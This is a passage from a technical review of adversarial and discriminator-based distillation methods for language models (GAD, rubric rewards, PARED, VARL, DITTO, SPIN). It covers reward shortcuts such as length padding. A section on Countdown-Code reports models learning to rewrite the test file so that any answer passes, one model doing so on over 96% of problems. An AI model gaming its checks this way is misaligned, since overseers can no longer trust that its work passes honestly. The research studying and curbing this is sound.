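Without its warm-up, the student starts so far from the teacher that the discriminator can easily tell them apart, and Ye and colleagues attribute the lower score to this gap. Easy negatives are especially unhelpful with GRPO because it compares the student's answers only with one another. If all eight of its answers begin with the same greeting, the discriminator can use the greeting to separate them perfectly from the teacher's answer, but not to identify the best of the eight. But this version also lost a whole pass of fine-tuning, which could explain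 part of the drop, and its score on the other tests barely changed.

Removing the discriminator's warm-up did more harm, leaving the student worse than fine-tuning alone had. In this version, the student had already been fine-tuned, but the discriminator started from the original Qwen model with an untrained scoring layer, so the student's first updates were based on almost arbitrary scores. This supports Fanconi and colleagues' decision to train their discriminator for 250 steps before the policy learned from it.

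A stronger discriminator didn't help either. Replacing the 3B student's discriminator with a 7B one lowered the main score from 48.9 to 47.8, and giving the 7B student a 14B discriminator lowered that student's score from 50.8 to 50.5. Bou and colleagues needed large discriminators for multiplication, where judging an answer requires working out the product. In chat, extra capacity may mostly help the discriminator recognise who wrote a response.

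The choice of loss mattered about as much as the student's warm-up. Replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with cross-entropy lowered the 3B student's main test score by a point and its average on the other tests from 47.9 to 46.4, almost the same average as fine-tuning gave.

The Bradley–Terry loss still has a weakness, which Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) identified in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*. Let $d$ be the score of the teacher's answer, and let $r_1,\ldots,r_N$ be the scores of the student's answers, with mean $\mu$. Because the loss is convex,

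$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\big(1+e^{r_i-d}\big)\;\ge\;\log\big(1+e^{\mu-d}\big),$$

with equality only when all the student's scores are the same. For any given average, the discriminator does best by not distinguishing between the student's answers at all, although GRPO needs it to. (Cross-entropy has the same property.) In practice, the scores differ because the discriminator can't easily raise the teacher's answers without also raising student answers that resemble them.

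When Cui and colleagues reran GAD, the scores were nearly equal within 8% to 9% of the groups throughout training. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so it turns these tiny differences, including noise, into full-sized updates. Cui and colleagues added a penalty that spreads the scores out and a transformation that amplifies the larger gaps. These changes raised the 3B student's main score from 48.4 to 50.2, as judged by another model.

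### How far the results hold

GAD avoided runaway length, but its answers were still longer than the teacher's. On the main test they averaged between 372 and 439 tokens, depending on the student, compared with 329 for GPT-5-Chat and about 320 after fine-tuning. A discriminator with fresh negatives should eventually penalise the extra length, since the difference distinguishes the student from the teacher, but evidently the penalty was too weak. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, so some of GAD's lead may be due to its longer answers. Cui and colleagues' changes cut the 3B student's average from 438 tokens to 328 and raised its score, so the extra length wasn't necessary for good results.

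For each method, Ye and colleagues also reported the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with an acceptable answer length. This somewhat inflates every method's scores and could hide drift in GAD's other checkpoints, but the frozen run's failure is too large for this selection to explain.

The main results use one teacher, GPT-5-Chat. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-14B as the teacher and two Llama students, GAD beat fine-tuning in seven of eight comparisons. Cui and colleagues found that GAD also beat fine-tuning on most tests when the teacher was Doubao-Seed-2.0, another commercial model. But with GPT-5-Chat and a 1B Llama student, GAD scored slightly lower than fine-tuning on the main test, 42.6 to 43.0.

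GAD's advantage also depends on the judge. With the 7B Qwen student, GAD led fine-tuning by an average of 1.65 points across Ye and colleagues' four tests. In the rerun by Ma and colleagues, the lead was 0.5, 0.1 or 1.9 points, depending on which of three models was the judge. With Llama-3.1-8B, the lead in the rerun was between 1.1 and 2.4 points, compared with 1.0 originally. Both reruns come from groups proposing improvements to GAD, who had less reason to tune the original method.

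GAD's results were less favorable on a test that needed no judge. Cui and colleagues measured a 1.5B Qwen student's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems after training on the chat data, where only 3.4% of prompts involved mathematics. Accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.0% with GAD and to 39.8% with fine-tuning.

### Replacing the discriminator with a rubric

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, argue that a single score is the wrong kind of feedback because it doesn't show what an answer lacks. Their method, ROPD, gives a language model four teacher answers and the student's eight current ones. The model writes 4 to 12 weighted yes-or-no criteria describing what the teacher does well and the student doesn't. It then checks each student answer against the criteria without being told who wrote it, and the weighted share of criteria met is the reward.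 The student's current answers still serve as negatives, but only when the model writes the criteria.

GPT-5.2-chat was the teacher, and it also wrote the criteria and did the checking. The student, Qwen3-4B, answered without extended reasoning. The table gives the student's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.2% |
| GAD's discriminator | 27.5% |
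| One overall score from the teacher | 62.5% |
| Rubric based on the student's answers only | 62.3% |
| Rubric based on the teacher's answers only | 61.4% |
| Rubric based on both, with one teacher answer | 47.1% |
| Rubric based on both, with four teacher answers | 65.0% |

The rubric explains little of GAD's poor result here. Asking the teacher for just an overall score gave 62.5%, so the rubric added only 2.5 points, less than one problem. Most of the gap is between GAD's discriminator, which is built from the student, and a much stronger model that reads every answer. Using the stronger model requires calling it throughout training, while GAD collects the teacher's answers once.

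Hong and colleagues suggest that the discriminator saturates when the student starts far from the teacher, so its scores barely distinguish the student's answers from one another. The warm-up results are consistent with this, but they didn't measure saturation. They found that rubric rewards ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 90% of the time, compared with 35% for the teacher's log-likelihood, but that comparison didn't include GAD's discriminator. GAD also gained only 0.2 points when the student used extended reasoning and started at 70.4%, much closer to the teacher's 80.8%. The student may still have written very differently from the teacher, but a simpler explanation is that a discriminator built from a 4B model can't distinguish correct from incorrect answers to difficult mathematics problems.

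The evidence for rubrics is also much weaker outside mathematics. In mathematics, each rubric could include a heavily weighted check of the final answer. On a test of medical conversations, ROPD raised the score by 1.6 points and GAD raised it by 0.3. Rubrics also don't prevent reward hacking. Hong and colleagues saw students exploit the criteria in fewer than 2% of answers, but *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a much worse case in medical training, where the score on a separate medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined while the rubric score kept rising to 72%.

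## Reading what the reward learned: PARED and VARL

When Ye and colleagues froze GAD's discriminator, the student's answers grew to about four times the teacher's length. The discriminator was a language model with billions of parameters, so its weights could not be read to explain why. Two systems from July 2026 control what the discriminator can use. PARED (projected alignment reward estimated from demonstrations), by Wiliński and colleagues, reduces each answer to eight named numbers and learns a readable weight for each. VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), the method in *Right in the Right Way*, trains the discriminator only on negatives that pass an automatic test, and can show it a summary of an answer instead of the answer itself.

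### Eight numbers for each answer

Two of PARED's features are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which a larger language model, Gemma-3-27B, gives on a scale from 1 to 10. Five more measure how much of the answer belongs to each of five topics, which a statistical model finds by grouping words that occur together. The last is the answer's length in tokens, divided by 2,048. If $z_1,\ldots,z_8$ are these numbers after scaling, the discriminator is

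$$D=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_i w_i z_i+\sum_{i\le j}w_{ij}\,z_i z_j\Big),$$

and the reward is $\log D$. Counting the squares and products, it has 44 weights and a constant. A greeting can affect the score only if it changes one of the eight numbers.

Wiliński and colleagues share the worry about authorship that led Sun and van der Schaar to drop the raw demonstrations. PARED keeps the demonstrations as positives but restricts the features, which also limits what a model can learn from the reward. Wiliński and colleagues prove that the best discriminator has all its weights at zero exactly when the demonstrations and the negatives have the same averages for all the features, their squares and their products. Every answer then gets the same reward. In the bread example, the discriminator could detect the wrong explanation of staling only if Gemma gave it a lower helpfulness score.

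In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 answered 2,000 prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset twice, once for an adult and once for a child. Each audience has its own discriminator, but both share one policy, Qwen2.5-3B. The demonstrations for the child include more refusals of risky requests, and the helpfulness scorer gives refusals 1 or 2 out of 10, so the two discriminators can learn different weights for the same feature.

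Training begins by fitting each discriminator to the demonstrations and the initial policy's answers. Then, at each of 1,250 steps, the policy generates four answers to each prompt, the discriminator scores them, and GRPO updates the policy with a KL coefficient of 0.01. After the first few steps, the discriminator is refitted to each new batch before scoring it.

The refit gives half the total weight to the initial data and half to a buffer of the policy's answers from the last 30 steps and the matching demonstrations. Each step of age multiplies a sample's weight by 0.9, so the latest six steps have about half the buffer's weight. In the density-ratio formula, $q$ is therefore an equal mixture of the initial policy and the recent ones. A refit changes only the 44 weights and the constant, not the topics.

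### A reward that paid for length

Wiliński and colleagues froze the initial discriminator in one run that started from the SFT model, and read its weights for length:

| Term | Adult discriminator | Child discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +2.57 | +3.75 |
| Length squared | +2.75 | +0.88 |
| Length × helpfulness | −1.78 | −4.52 |
| Length × harmlessness | +2.68 | +4.32 |

The effect of length also depends on the other features, so the first row alone doesn't show all of it. Leaving topics aside, lengthening a firm refusal that scores 1 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 3.5 to the adult discriminator's log-odds and 3.8 to the child's. For an answer that scores 9 on both, the increases are 2.7 and 2.0. Padding therefore raises the log-odds in every case, and for children the increase is almost twice as large for the refusal as for the helpful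 answer.

The policy learned to write longer answers. Their mean length rose from 574 tokens in the first 50 steps to 1,480 in the last 50, while the demonstrations averaged 532. In a matching run with refitting, the mean rose only from 553 to 648.

The second warning sign was the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the AUROC in the R-AIRL experiment. Here it is the chance that a random demonstration outscores a random policy answer. With the frozen reward, it fell to 0.076 on held-out prompts, so the policy's answer outscored the demonstration about 92% of the time. A policy that matched the demonstrations would have an AUC of 0.5. A policy can get well below 0.5 only by pushing some rewarded combination of features past the level found in the demonstrations, and this one did so with length. A low AUC also means that the discriminator is out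 of date, since reversing all its weights would separate the current answers better. With refitting, the AUC ended near 0.54. The AUC can be tracked during training without a judge to decide which answers are better.

The demonstrations were slightly shorter than the policy's early answers, so a simple difference between the two sources doesn't explain the discriminator's positive weights for length. A likelier explanation is that the discriminator had very little to learn from. Fine-tuning had already brought the policy close to the demonstrations on the eight features, and in the refitted run the AUC began at only 0.522. Weights fitted to such a small difference may mostly reflect chance patterns in the training sample, and freezing them gives the policy 1,250 steps to exploit those patterns.

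The run that started from the instruct model, which hadn't been trained on the demonstrations, fits this explanation. Its answers were easier to tell from the demonstrations, with a starting AUC of 0.831 in the refitted version, and freezing the reward didn't produce runaway length. At the last measurement, its answers typically differed in length from the demonstrations by 92 tokens for adults and 53 for children. In the frozen run from the SFT model, where the discriminator was trained on negatives closer to the demonstrations, the differences were 948 and 987 tokens.

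### Refreshing the negatives or removing the feature

Wiliński and colleagues repeated the comparison without the length feature. The table gives each policy's win rate against the original instruct model. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every pair in both orders, and the win rates exclude pairs where its answer changed with the order.

| Features | Starting model | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
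| Eight, with length | Instruct | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Eight, with length | SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Seven, without length | Instruct | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Seven, without length | SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The SFT model won 79.0% before any reinforcement learning, so training on the frozen reward that included length made it much worse, while refitting that reward made it better. When the reward excluded length, the frozen version also improved the SFT model, and refitting made little difference. The benefit of fresh negatives therefore depends on which shortcuts the discriminator can use. A frozen reward may be enough if the trainer knows the shortcut and can remove it, but refitting is more useful when the shortcut is unknown, as it usually is with a discriminator that reads the whole answer.

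Comparisons between the seven-feature and eight-feature rows are less reliable because the judge scored them in separate batches. Each setting also seems to have had only one training run, so the small differences in the last two rows could easily be noise. The failure in the frozen setting is too large to be noise. When the judge compared the two eight-feature policies from the SFT model directly, the refitted one won 84.2% of the decided pairs.

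Better imitation doesn't explain the improvement over SFT. Wiliński and colleagues measured the distance between the policy's features and the demonstrations' features using squared maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions match. Refitted training reduced this distance from 0.065 to 0.020 when it started from the instruct model, but increased it from 0.0075 to 0.0236 when it started from the SFT model, even though the judge preferred the resulting answers. The AUC stayed close to 0.5 throughout the run from the SFT model, so an AUC near 0.5 shows only that this discriminator can't rank one group above the other, not that the policy matches the demonstrations.

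Some of the improvement may come from Gemma's scores. Wiliński and colleagues trained baseline policies to increase the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no discriminator. From the instruct model, this did as well as PARED, at 72.4%. From the SFT model it reached only 73.8%, so the reward seems to have learned something useful from the demonstrations about how to combine the features. The result reversed for Gemma 3-4B. Starting from its SFT version, maximising the two scores directly won 75.9% against the original model, while PARED won 61.8%.

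### The same pairs without a separate reward

DPO can also train a policy directly on contrast pairs. Wiliński and colleagues used the demonstrations as the preferred answers and saved outputs from a Qwen policy as the rejected ones. Starting from the instruct model, DPO had a 46.9% win rate against that model before training. The 95% interval was 42.4% to 51.5%, which includes 50%, so DPO may have made no difference. Starting from the SFT model, DPO reached 82.0%, compared with 79.0% for SFT alone and 85.8% for refitted PARED.

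These results don't show that DPO needs a fine-tuned model. Sun and van der Schaar started from the base model, ran DPO on demonstrations and base-model answers, and got good results. The DPO run here had only 250 steps, a low learning rate and a $\beta$ of 0.5, which holds the policy close to its reference. In 344 of the 800 comparisons, the judge changed its verdict when the order of the answers was reversed, as one would expect if the two models' answers were about equally good.

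The DPO runs also used saved negatives and the full text, whereas PARED used fresh negatives and eight features. The comparison therefore can't isolate the value of a readable reward or of refreshing the negatives. For Gemma, the rejected answers still came from Qwen, so Gemma trained partly on another model's mistakes. DPO raised Gemma's SFT model from 50.1% to 54.2%.

Best-of-16 selection shows more clearly what the discriminators had learned. They separated GPT-5.1's answers from GPT-OSS-20B's well but were much less useful for choosing among GPT-OSS-20B's own. Selection produced a modest gain, mostly on the child prompts, where the selected answer won 62.7% of decided comparisons. On the adult prompts it won 54.1%, with an interval that included 50%.

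A control experiment suggests that more than half of the discriminators' lead over chance in separating the sources came from the difference between the two models. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the audience instructions used for the demonstrations and one with neutral instructions, the AUC was 0.676. When GPT-OSS-20B wrote the negatives, the AUC for both audiences together was 0.875. The difference between the models could include real differences in quality as well as habits, since GPT-5.1 is the stronger model.

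### Negatives that pass a test

VARL is for tasks where an automatic checker, or verifier, can already recognise a correct answer, but where correctness isn't all that matters. A program can pass its tests and still be a needless rewrite of someone else's code. VARL's reward is

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}D\big(\phi(y),x\big) & \text{if } y \text{ passes the verifier},\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

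Here $\phi$ is a feature map that converts the answer into the discriminator's input. The reward is gated, meaning that an answer gets credit for resembling the demonstrations only if it passes. The reward uses the probability $D$ because $D$ is never negative. With the log-odds, a correct answer that looked unlike the demonstrations could score below zero, and the policy would then get a higher reward for failing.

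The discriminator's score doesn't affect failing answers, so the discriminator needs only passing answers as negatives. Suppose all the demonstrations pass and the policy passes half the time. By the formula from Curci and colleagues, a classifier based only on correctness would be 75% accurate. After the trainer discards the failing negatives, both answers in every pair pass, and the same classifier is only 50% accurate. To lower its loss, the discriminator must find some other difference between the human answers and the policy's correct ones.

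A perfect discriminator wouldn't need the filter. If the policy passes with probability $\alpha(x)$, then keeping only its passing answers divides their probabilities by $\alpha(x)$. The best score for a passing answer becomes

$$s^*(x,y)=\log p_{\text{demo}}(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x)+\log\alpha(x).$$

The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it doesn't change their order. The filter can improve the ranking only because real discriminators don't reach the best score.

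VARL updates its discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch falls below 80%, so that it doesn't get too far ahead of the policy. If the policy passed 20% of the time, the discriminator could reach 90% accuracy by judging correctness alone, and the updates could stop before it learned anything about style. *TAD* (2026), a method for training robot policies, trains its discriminator with target labels of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0, which keeps the ideal log-odds between −2.2 and 2.2.

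It isn't clear that VARL's discriminators could detect correctness. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B learned to repair Python programs from 22,000 human fixes. VARL raised its accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept its edits about as small as the human ones. Training on the verifier alone gave similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs. Training on the discriminator alone, with no filter, kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy. The model should have become more accurate if the discriminator had used correctness as a strong cue.

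In story writing, the verifier was a language model that compared each generated story with the human story for the same prompt, and a story passed the filter if it won. Every negative was therefore a story that the verifier preferred to the demonstration. Contrast pairs usually assume that the demonstration is better, so by the verifier's judgement all the labels were wrong. This does less harm in VARL because the verifier judges quality, and the discriminator has to learn only how people write.

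The division of labour worked fairly well. A different judge, GPT-5.5, chose VARL's stories over the human ones 22% of the time, compared with 2% for the starting model's. A model trained on the verifier alone scored slightly higher, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories. VARL's stories stayed closer to the human mix of tones and styles.

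### What the discriminator reads

For program repair, the feature map only removes the model's reasoning and leaves the code. For stories, it replaces each story with a description written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the discriminator receives instead of the story. The description covers plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, with at most three sentences under each heading.

*Right in the Right Way* compares this with a discriminator that reads the stories themselves. That discriminator relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short during training. With summaries, training was steadier and the verifier's reward was higher.

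Refreshing removed the length shortcut in PARED, but not here. When a discriminator learns that human stories are longer, the policy writes longer stories until they exceed the human ones, and the next updates make them shorter again. PARED may have avoided these swings because it has few parameters and gives the initial data half the weight in fitting, but no experiment tests that explanation.

The summaries hid the wording and most of the information about length, but they also added another model's opinion of whether a story was coherent or original. PARED's helpfulness and harmlessness scores also do both. Neither experiment shows how much of the benefit came from hiding shortcuts and how much from the extra model's judgement.

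An older approach keeps the features unchanged and trains the discriminator to ignore the irrelevant ones. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) did this for robots that learn from camera images. The trainer collects expert and learner images that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as frames from the start of an episode, before the robot has done much. The discriminator is trained to tell the expert from the learner in general, but not on these images. The trainer needs some examples of what is irrelevant but doesn't have to list everything that matters.

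*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal activations of a fixed language model as features and rewards the policy for bringing their averages closer to the demonstrations' averages. On coding and translation, the method was more accurate than SFT and matched training with a verifier. It doesn't train a discriminator, so there is none to go stale, but the features are unlabeled, so a trainer can't simply remove length from them.

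Researchers can also name a reward's features after training it. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward to distinguish a model's answers after training on human preferences from its answers before. It then broke the reward into separate contributions using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits internal activations into parts that are easier to interpret. Because the negatives came from the earlier model, the reward captured whatever preference training had changed, including any bad behavior it introduced. Contributions that were unusually large on known examples of reward hacking identified other hacked answers with more than 90% precision. The method needs those known examples, so it is better at finding more cases of a familiar problem than at discovering a new one.

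### When the test itself has a loophole

A model can also exploit the verifier. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a model must combine a few numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another that contains the test, and returns both. It can solve the problem or rewrite the test so that anything passes. Running the original test afterwards shows which it did.

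Filtering solutions with a flawed test keeps the ones that cheat to pass it. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of those cheated, yet fine-tuning on this set led several models to learn to cheat during later reinforcement learning, which they hadn't done before. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated on more than 96% of problems by the end.

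The VARL experiment used Qwen2.5-3B and deliberately made 10% of the demonstrations hacks. SFT followed by reinforcement learning on the flawed test gave a hacking rate above 96%, with or without a KL penalty. VARL's hacking rate rose briefly around step 30 but fell again to about 1%, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

VARL's filter probably helped here because it used the flawed test. Hacked answers pass that test, so they stay among the negatives, and the discriminator can learn that the policy rewrites the test more often than the demonstrator does. A filter that used the original test would have removed them. Hacks would then have appeared only among the demonstrations, and the discriminator might have learned to reward them.

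Even so, matching the demonstrations can't fully explain a rate of 1%. Suppose the discriminator's output depends only on whether an answer is a hack. If half of the policy's passing answers are hacks, the ideal $D$ is 0.17 for a hack and 0.64 for an honest solution. But if only 1% are hacks, $D$ is 0.91 for a hack and 0.48 for an honest solution, because hacks are now more typical of the demonstrations. A perfect discriminator would therefore push the hack rate up to at least the demonstrations' 10%. The rate may have stayed lower because half of each discriminator batch comes from a store of passing answers from the whole run, which would have kept the hacks from around step 30 among the negatives.

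### Which part of VARL did the work?

VARL combines several changes, and *Right in the Right Way* tests only some of them separately:

| Part | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map | Summaries or raw text, on stories | Summaries gave a higher verifier reward and steadier training |
| Gating | Multiplying or adding the two rewards | Little difference on program repair, but multiplying did much better on Countdown-Code |
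| Verifier filter | None with the rest unchanged | Unknown |
| Refreshing the discriminator | None against a frozen one | Unknown |

Gating mattered on Countdown-Code because adding the rewards can favour hacks even when the discriminator scores them low. Suppose the discriminator gives 0.05 to hacks, which always pass, and 0.6 to honest attempts, which pass 20% of the time. If this score is multiplied by the pass reward of 1 or 0, a hack earns 0.05 and an honest attempt averages 0.12. If the two are added, a hack earns 1.05 and an honest attempt averages 0.80. Program repair had no such easy way to pass, so the two versions behaved much alike.

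The discriminator-only runs can't isolate the filter's effect, because they removed both the verifier from the reward and the filter from discriminator training. These runs did not improve accuracy, which shows that the verifier was needed somewhere, but not that the negatives had to pass it. A direct test would keep the multiplied reward and train the discriminator on all of the policy's answers.

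## Ranking demonstrations above a history of models: DITTO and mixed opponents

Like VARL, DITTO (demonstration iterated task optimisation) keeps the policy's earlier answers, but it uses some of them as the better answer in a pair. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* to teach a language model one person's writing style from fewer than ten demonstrations. Like SPIN, DITTO has no separate discriminator.

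### Three kinds of pair

DITTO first fine-tunes the model briefly on the demonstrations, stopping before the model memorises them. The fine-tuned model then writes ten answers to each demonstration's prompt, and DPO trains the model on pairs built from those answers. In the main experiments, DPO ran for 40 steps, and the current model wrote a new set of answers every ten steps. The old answers stayed in the pool of answers.

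About 70% of the pairs are online pairs, which rank a demonstration above an answer from the current model. Another 20% are replay pairs, which rank a demonstration above an answer from an earlier model. The last 10% are intermodel pairs, which rank a later model's answer above an earlier model's.

Call the fine-tuned model M0, and call the models that come out of the first and second rounds M1 and M2. The first three rounds then use these pairs:

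| Round | Online | Replay | Intermodel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demonstration over M0 | None yet | None yet |
| 2 | Demonstration over M1 | Demonstration over M0 | M1 over M0 |
| 3 | Demonstration over M2 | Demonstration over M1 or M0 | M2 over M1, M2 over M0, M1 over M0 |

Shaikh and colleagues worried about overfitting. If training compares a demonstration only with the current model's answers, it lowers the probability of only those answers. Replay pairs widen the range of rejected text, but the preferred text is still always one of a handful of demonstrations. Intermodel pairs add other preferred text. The general idea comes from *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022), which trains an explicit reward to satisfy rankings between an expert and a learner, including automatically generated ones.

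Shaikh and colleagues expected the full ranking to push early answers down more than later ones, but within a single batch the newest answers receive most of the downward push. In the third round, M2's answers receive 70% of the net push, M1's 11% and M0's 19%, assuming that the pairs within each kind are equally common and that the score gaps are still small enough for every pair to have about the same influence. Without the intermodel pairs, the split would be 78%, 11% and 11%, so at this stage those pairs have much the same effect as a few more old negatives.

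### Seven texts from each author

The main test used 20 authors, ten of them students who had written about controversial topics and ten of them journalists. Each author had seven training texts and a separate copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct. GPT-4 then read a real text by the author and picked which of two generated texts sounded more like that author. The table gives each method's average win rate against the others. Few-shot prompting means putting the seven texts into the prompt.

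| Method | Students | Journalists |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| Few-shot prompting, GPT-4 | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Few-shot prompting, Mistral | 46.9% | 40.4% |

DITTO beat fine-tuning by about 12 points on average and SPIN by 20. It was also more consistent. Its win rate across the student authors ranged from 58% to 82%, while fine-tuning's ranged from 18% to 86%. DITTO's lead over few-shot GPT-4 on the student texts wasn't statistically significant. Given two human texts on the same topic, the judge picked the right author 82% of the time.

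A user study used human judges instead of GPT-4. Sixteen people, many of them PhD students, each wrote four demonstration emails, often by editing a GPT-4 draft. They then compared emails on new tasks without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, fine-tuning 55.5%, few-shot GPT-4 51.6%, and prompts that the participants wrote and refined themselves 46.9%. The study didn't include SPIN, so the evidence that DITTO beats SPIN comes only from GPT-4's judgements.

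The specialised models lost some general ability. One author's model solved 31% of a set of programming problems before training and 13% after. Shaikh and colleagues avoided the loss by sending programming requests to the original model.

*Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) later retested DITTO by comparing its output with text that students and journalists had written themselves. (Cho also worked on DITTO.) The judge preferred DITTO's text 25% of the time for students and 10% for journalists, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell the two apart. Few-shot prompting of Claude 3 Sonnet beat DITTO in 74% and 86.5% of comparisons, respectively. This is limited evidence about the training method, since DITTO ran on a much smaller model, but it weakens the practical case for training such a model.

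Cho and colleagues also used negatives without training on them, by adding the model's failed attempts to the prompt with explanations of how each differs from the author's text. On the student texts, GPT-4o's win rate against the authors was 31% with its own failures in the prompt and 18% with the prompt developed for Claude. Claude's win rate was 54.5% with its own prompt and 42.5% with GPT-4o's. Changing only the model that wrote the explanations made almost no difference. A model's own mistakes therefore seem to make better negatives than another model's, even when they only appear in a prompt.

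### Which pairs mattered

Shaikh and colleagues removed parts of DITTO one at a time, using the student texts:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full DITTO | 70.1% |
| No intermodel pairs | 68.1% |
| No replay pairs | 63.6% |
| All negatives written at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference policy updated every round | 45.8% |

DITTO scored two points lower without intermodel pairs. This drop is too small to show that the pairs help, since the standard error of DITTO's average on the student texts in the main test was 2.3 points. Replay made a clearer difference.

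Generating all the negatives at the start lowered the score by almost 13 points. This change removes new answers, but it also rules out replay and intermodel pairs as DITTO defines them, because the pool contains only M0's answers. The version without replay still generated new answers during training, and it scored six points higher than the version that never did. Both new and old answers therefore seem useful here.

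Updating the reference policy, as SPIN does, hurt performance the most. In theory, updating lets a policy that matches the demonstrations stay unchanged, but matching seven texts exactly would mean memorising them. A fixed reference keeps pulling the policy back toward its starting model, which probably helps with so little data.

### When the later model isn't better

Online and replay pairs rest on the fairly safe assumption that the person's own writing is the best example of their style. Intermodel pairs rest on the assumption that each round improves the model, which Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge isn't guaranteed. In their own results, average performance fell by 3.4% from the first round to the second, then rose to 31.5% above the first by the fourth. It declined after more than six rounds.

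SPIN's results are even less steady. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran SPIN on Llama-3.1-8B and measured the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4. The win rate started at 8.7%, fell to 5.6% after the first round, rose to 7.1%, fell to 5.0%, and ended at 8.9% after the fourth.

With intermodel pairs alone, the best possible score is

$$s^*(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)+c(x),$$

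where $\pi_{t-1}$ and $\pi_t$ are the earlier and later models. This rewards whatever the last round changed, for better or worse, just as Sun and van der Schaar's reward from SFT answers over base-model answers did for fine-tuning.

Geng and colleagues tested the effect of such pairs in isolation. In the bold-headings experiment, the model usually wrote 5.9 headings per answer. It wrote 6.1 after DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings, and 1.1 after training to prefer two headings to three. In a test of general ability, training Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own answers to a smaller model's raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it on the reverse preference lowered the score to 63.2. Intermodel pairs should therefore do little if a round changes nothing, but they should make the model worse after a bad round.

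In DITTO, the demonstrations usually outweigh the intermodel pairs. Suppose an author never opens an email with "I hope this finds you well", M0 does so in 10% of emails, and M1, after a bad round, does so in 40%. While the score gaps are small, the push against the phrase in the second round is $0.7\times0.4+0.2\times0.1=0.30$. The intermodel pairs push the other way by $0.1\times(0.4-0.1)=0.03$, canceling a tenth of the correction.

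The intermodel pairs can gain influence as training continues. Under the DPO loss, a pair with a score gap of 3 has a weight of about 0.05, while a pair with no gap has a weight of 0.5. If training has opened a gap of 3 on all the demonstration pairs and none on the intermodel pairs, the 10% of pairs that are intermodel supply more than half of the total weight. Forty steps may be too few for this to happen, but it is a reason to be cautious about longer runs.

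Like DITTO, *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) ranked a learner's later attempts above its earlier ones, in this case on simulated robots. The resulting rewards usually worked about as well as rewards learned from the true ranking. In a separate test on one robot, the method tolerated up to about 15% wrongly ordered pairs. But the learner was training on the true reward, so it had a reason to improve that didn't depend on the rankings. DITTO's models train on rankings that assume they improve each round, so if a round makes the model worse, the new labels are wrong and favour whatever went wrong.

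T-SPIN, from Wang and colleagues, makes a similar assumption by ranking the latest answer above the initial model's. Temporal self-rewarding instead has the current model score answers from itself and from the initial model, and uses the lowest-scoring one as the negative, whichever model wrote it. After four rounds on Llama-3.1-8B, this gave a length-corrected win rate of 25.7%, compared with 19.9% when all the answers came from the current model. The method uses no demonstrations, so we can't infer from this result how much DITTO would gain from the same check. The check would also be hard to apply to a personal style that the scoring model hasn't learned.

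### Playing against several past models

*Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) keeps the demonstration as the better answer in every pair, as in SPIN, but changes the reference policy and the models that generate the negatives.

Using a history of models as negatives comes from fictitious play, a 1951 method for finding good strategies in repeated games. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes it as counting how often the opponent has made each move, then playing the best response to those frequencies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always answers the opponent's last move can keep cycling through the same moves. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) explains that training against the whole past can avoid such cycles.

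Whole text answers rarely repeat, so instead of counting moves, Alami and colleagues draw each negative from one of the last $h$ models, chosen with equal probability. The published SPIN algorithm uses only the latest model ($h=1$). Full fictitious play uses all earlier models, so with three past models, each supplies a third of the negatives on average.

The other change adds a second KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the model it had before any self-play. The penalty on moving away from the previous policy $\pi_{t-1}$ gets weight $\alpha$, and the penalty on moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gets weight $1-\alpha$. Together they equal a single penalty, up to a constant, with a new reference policy:

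$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}.$$

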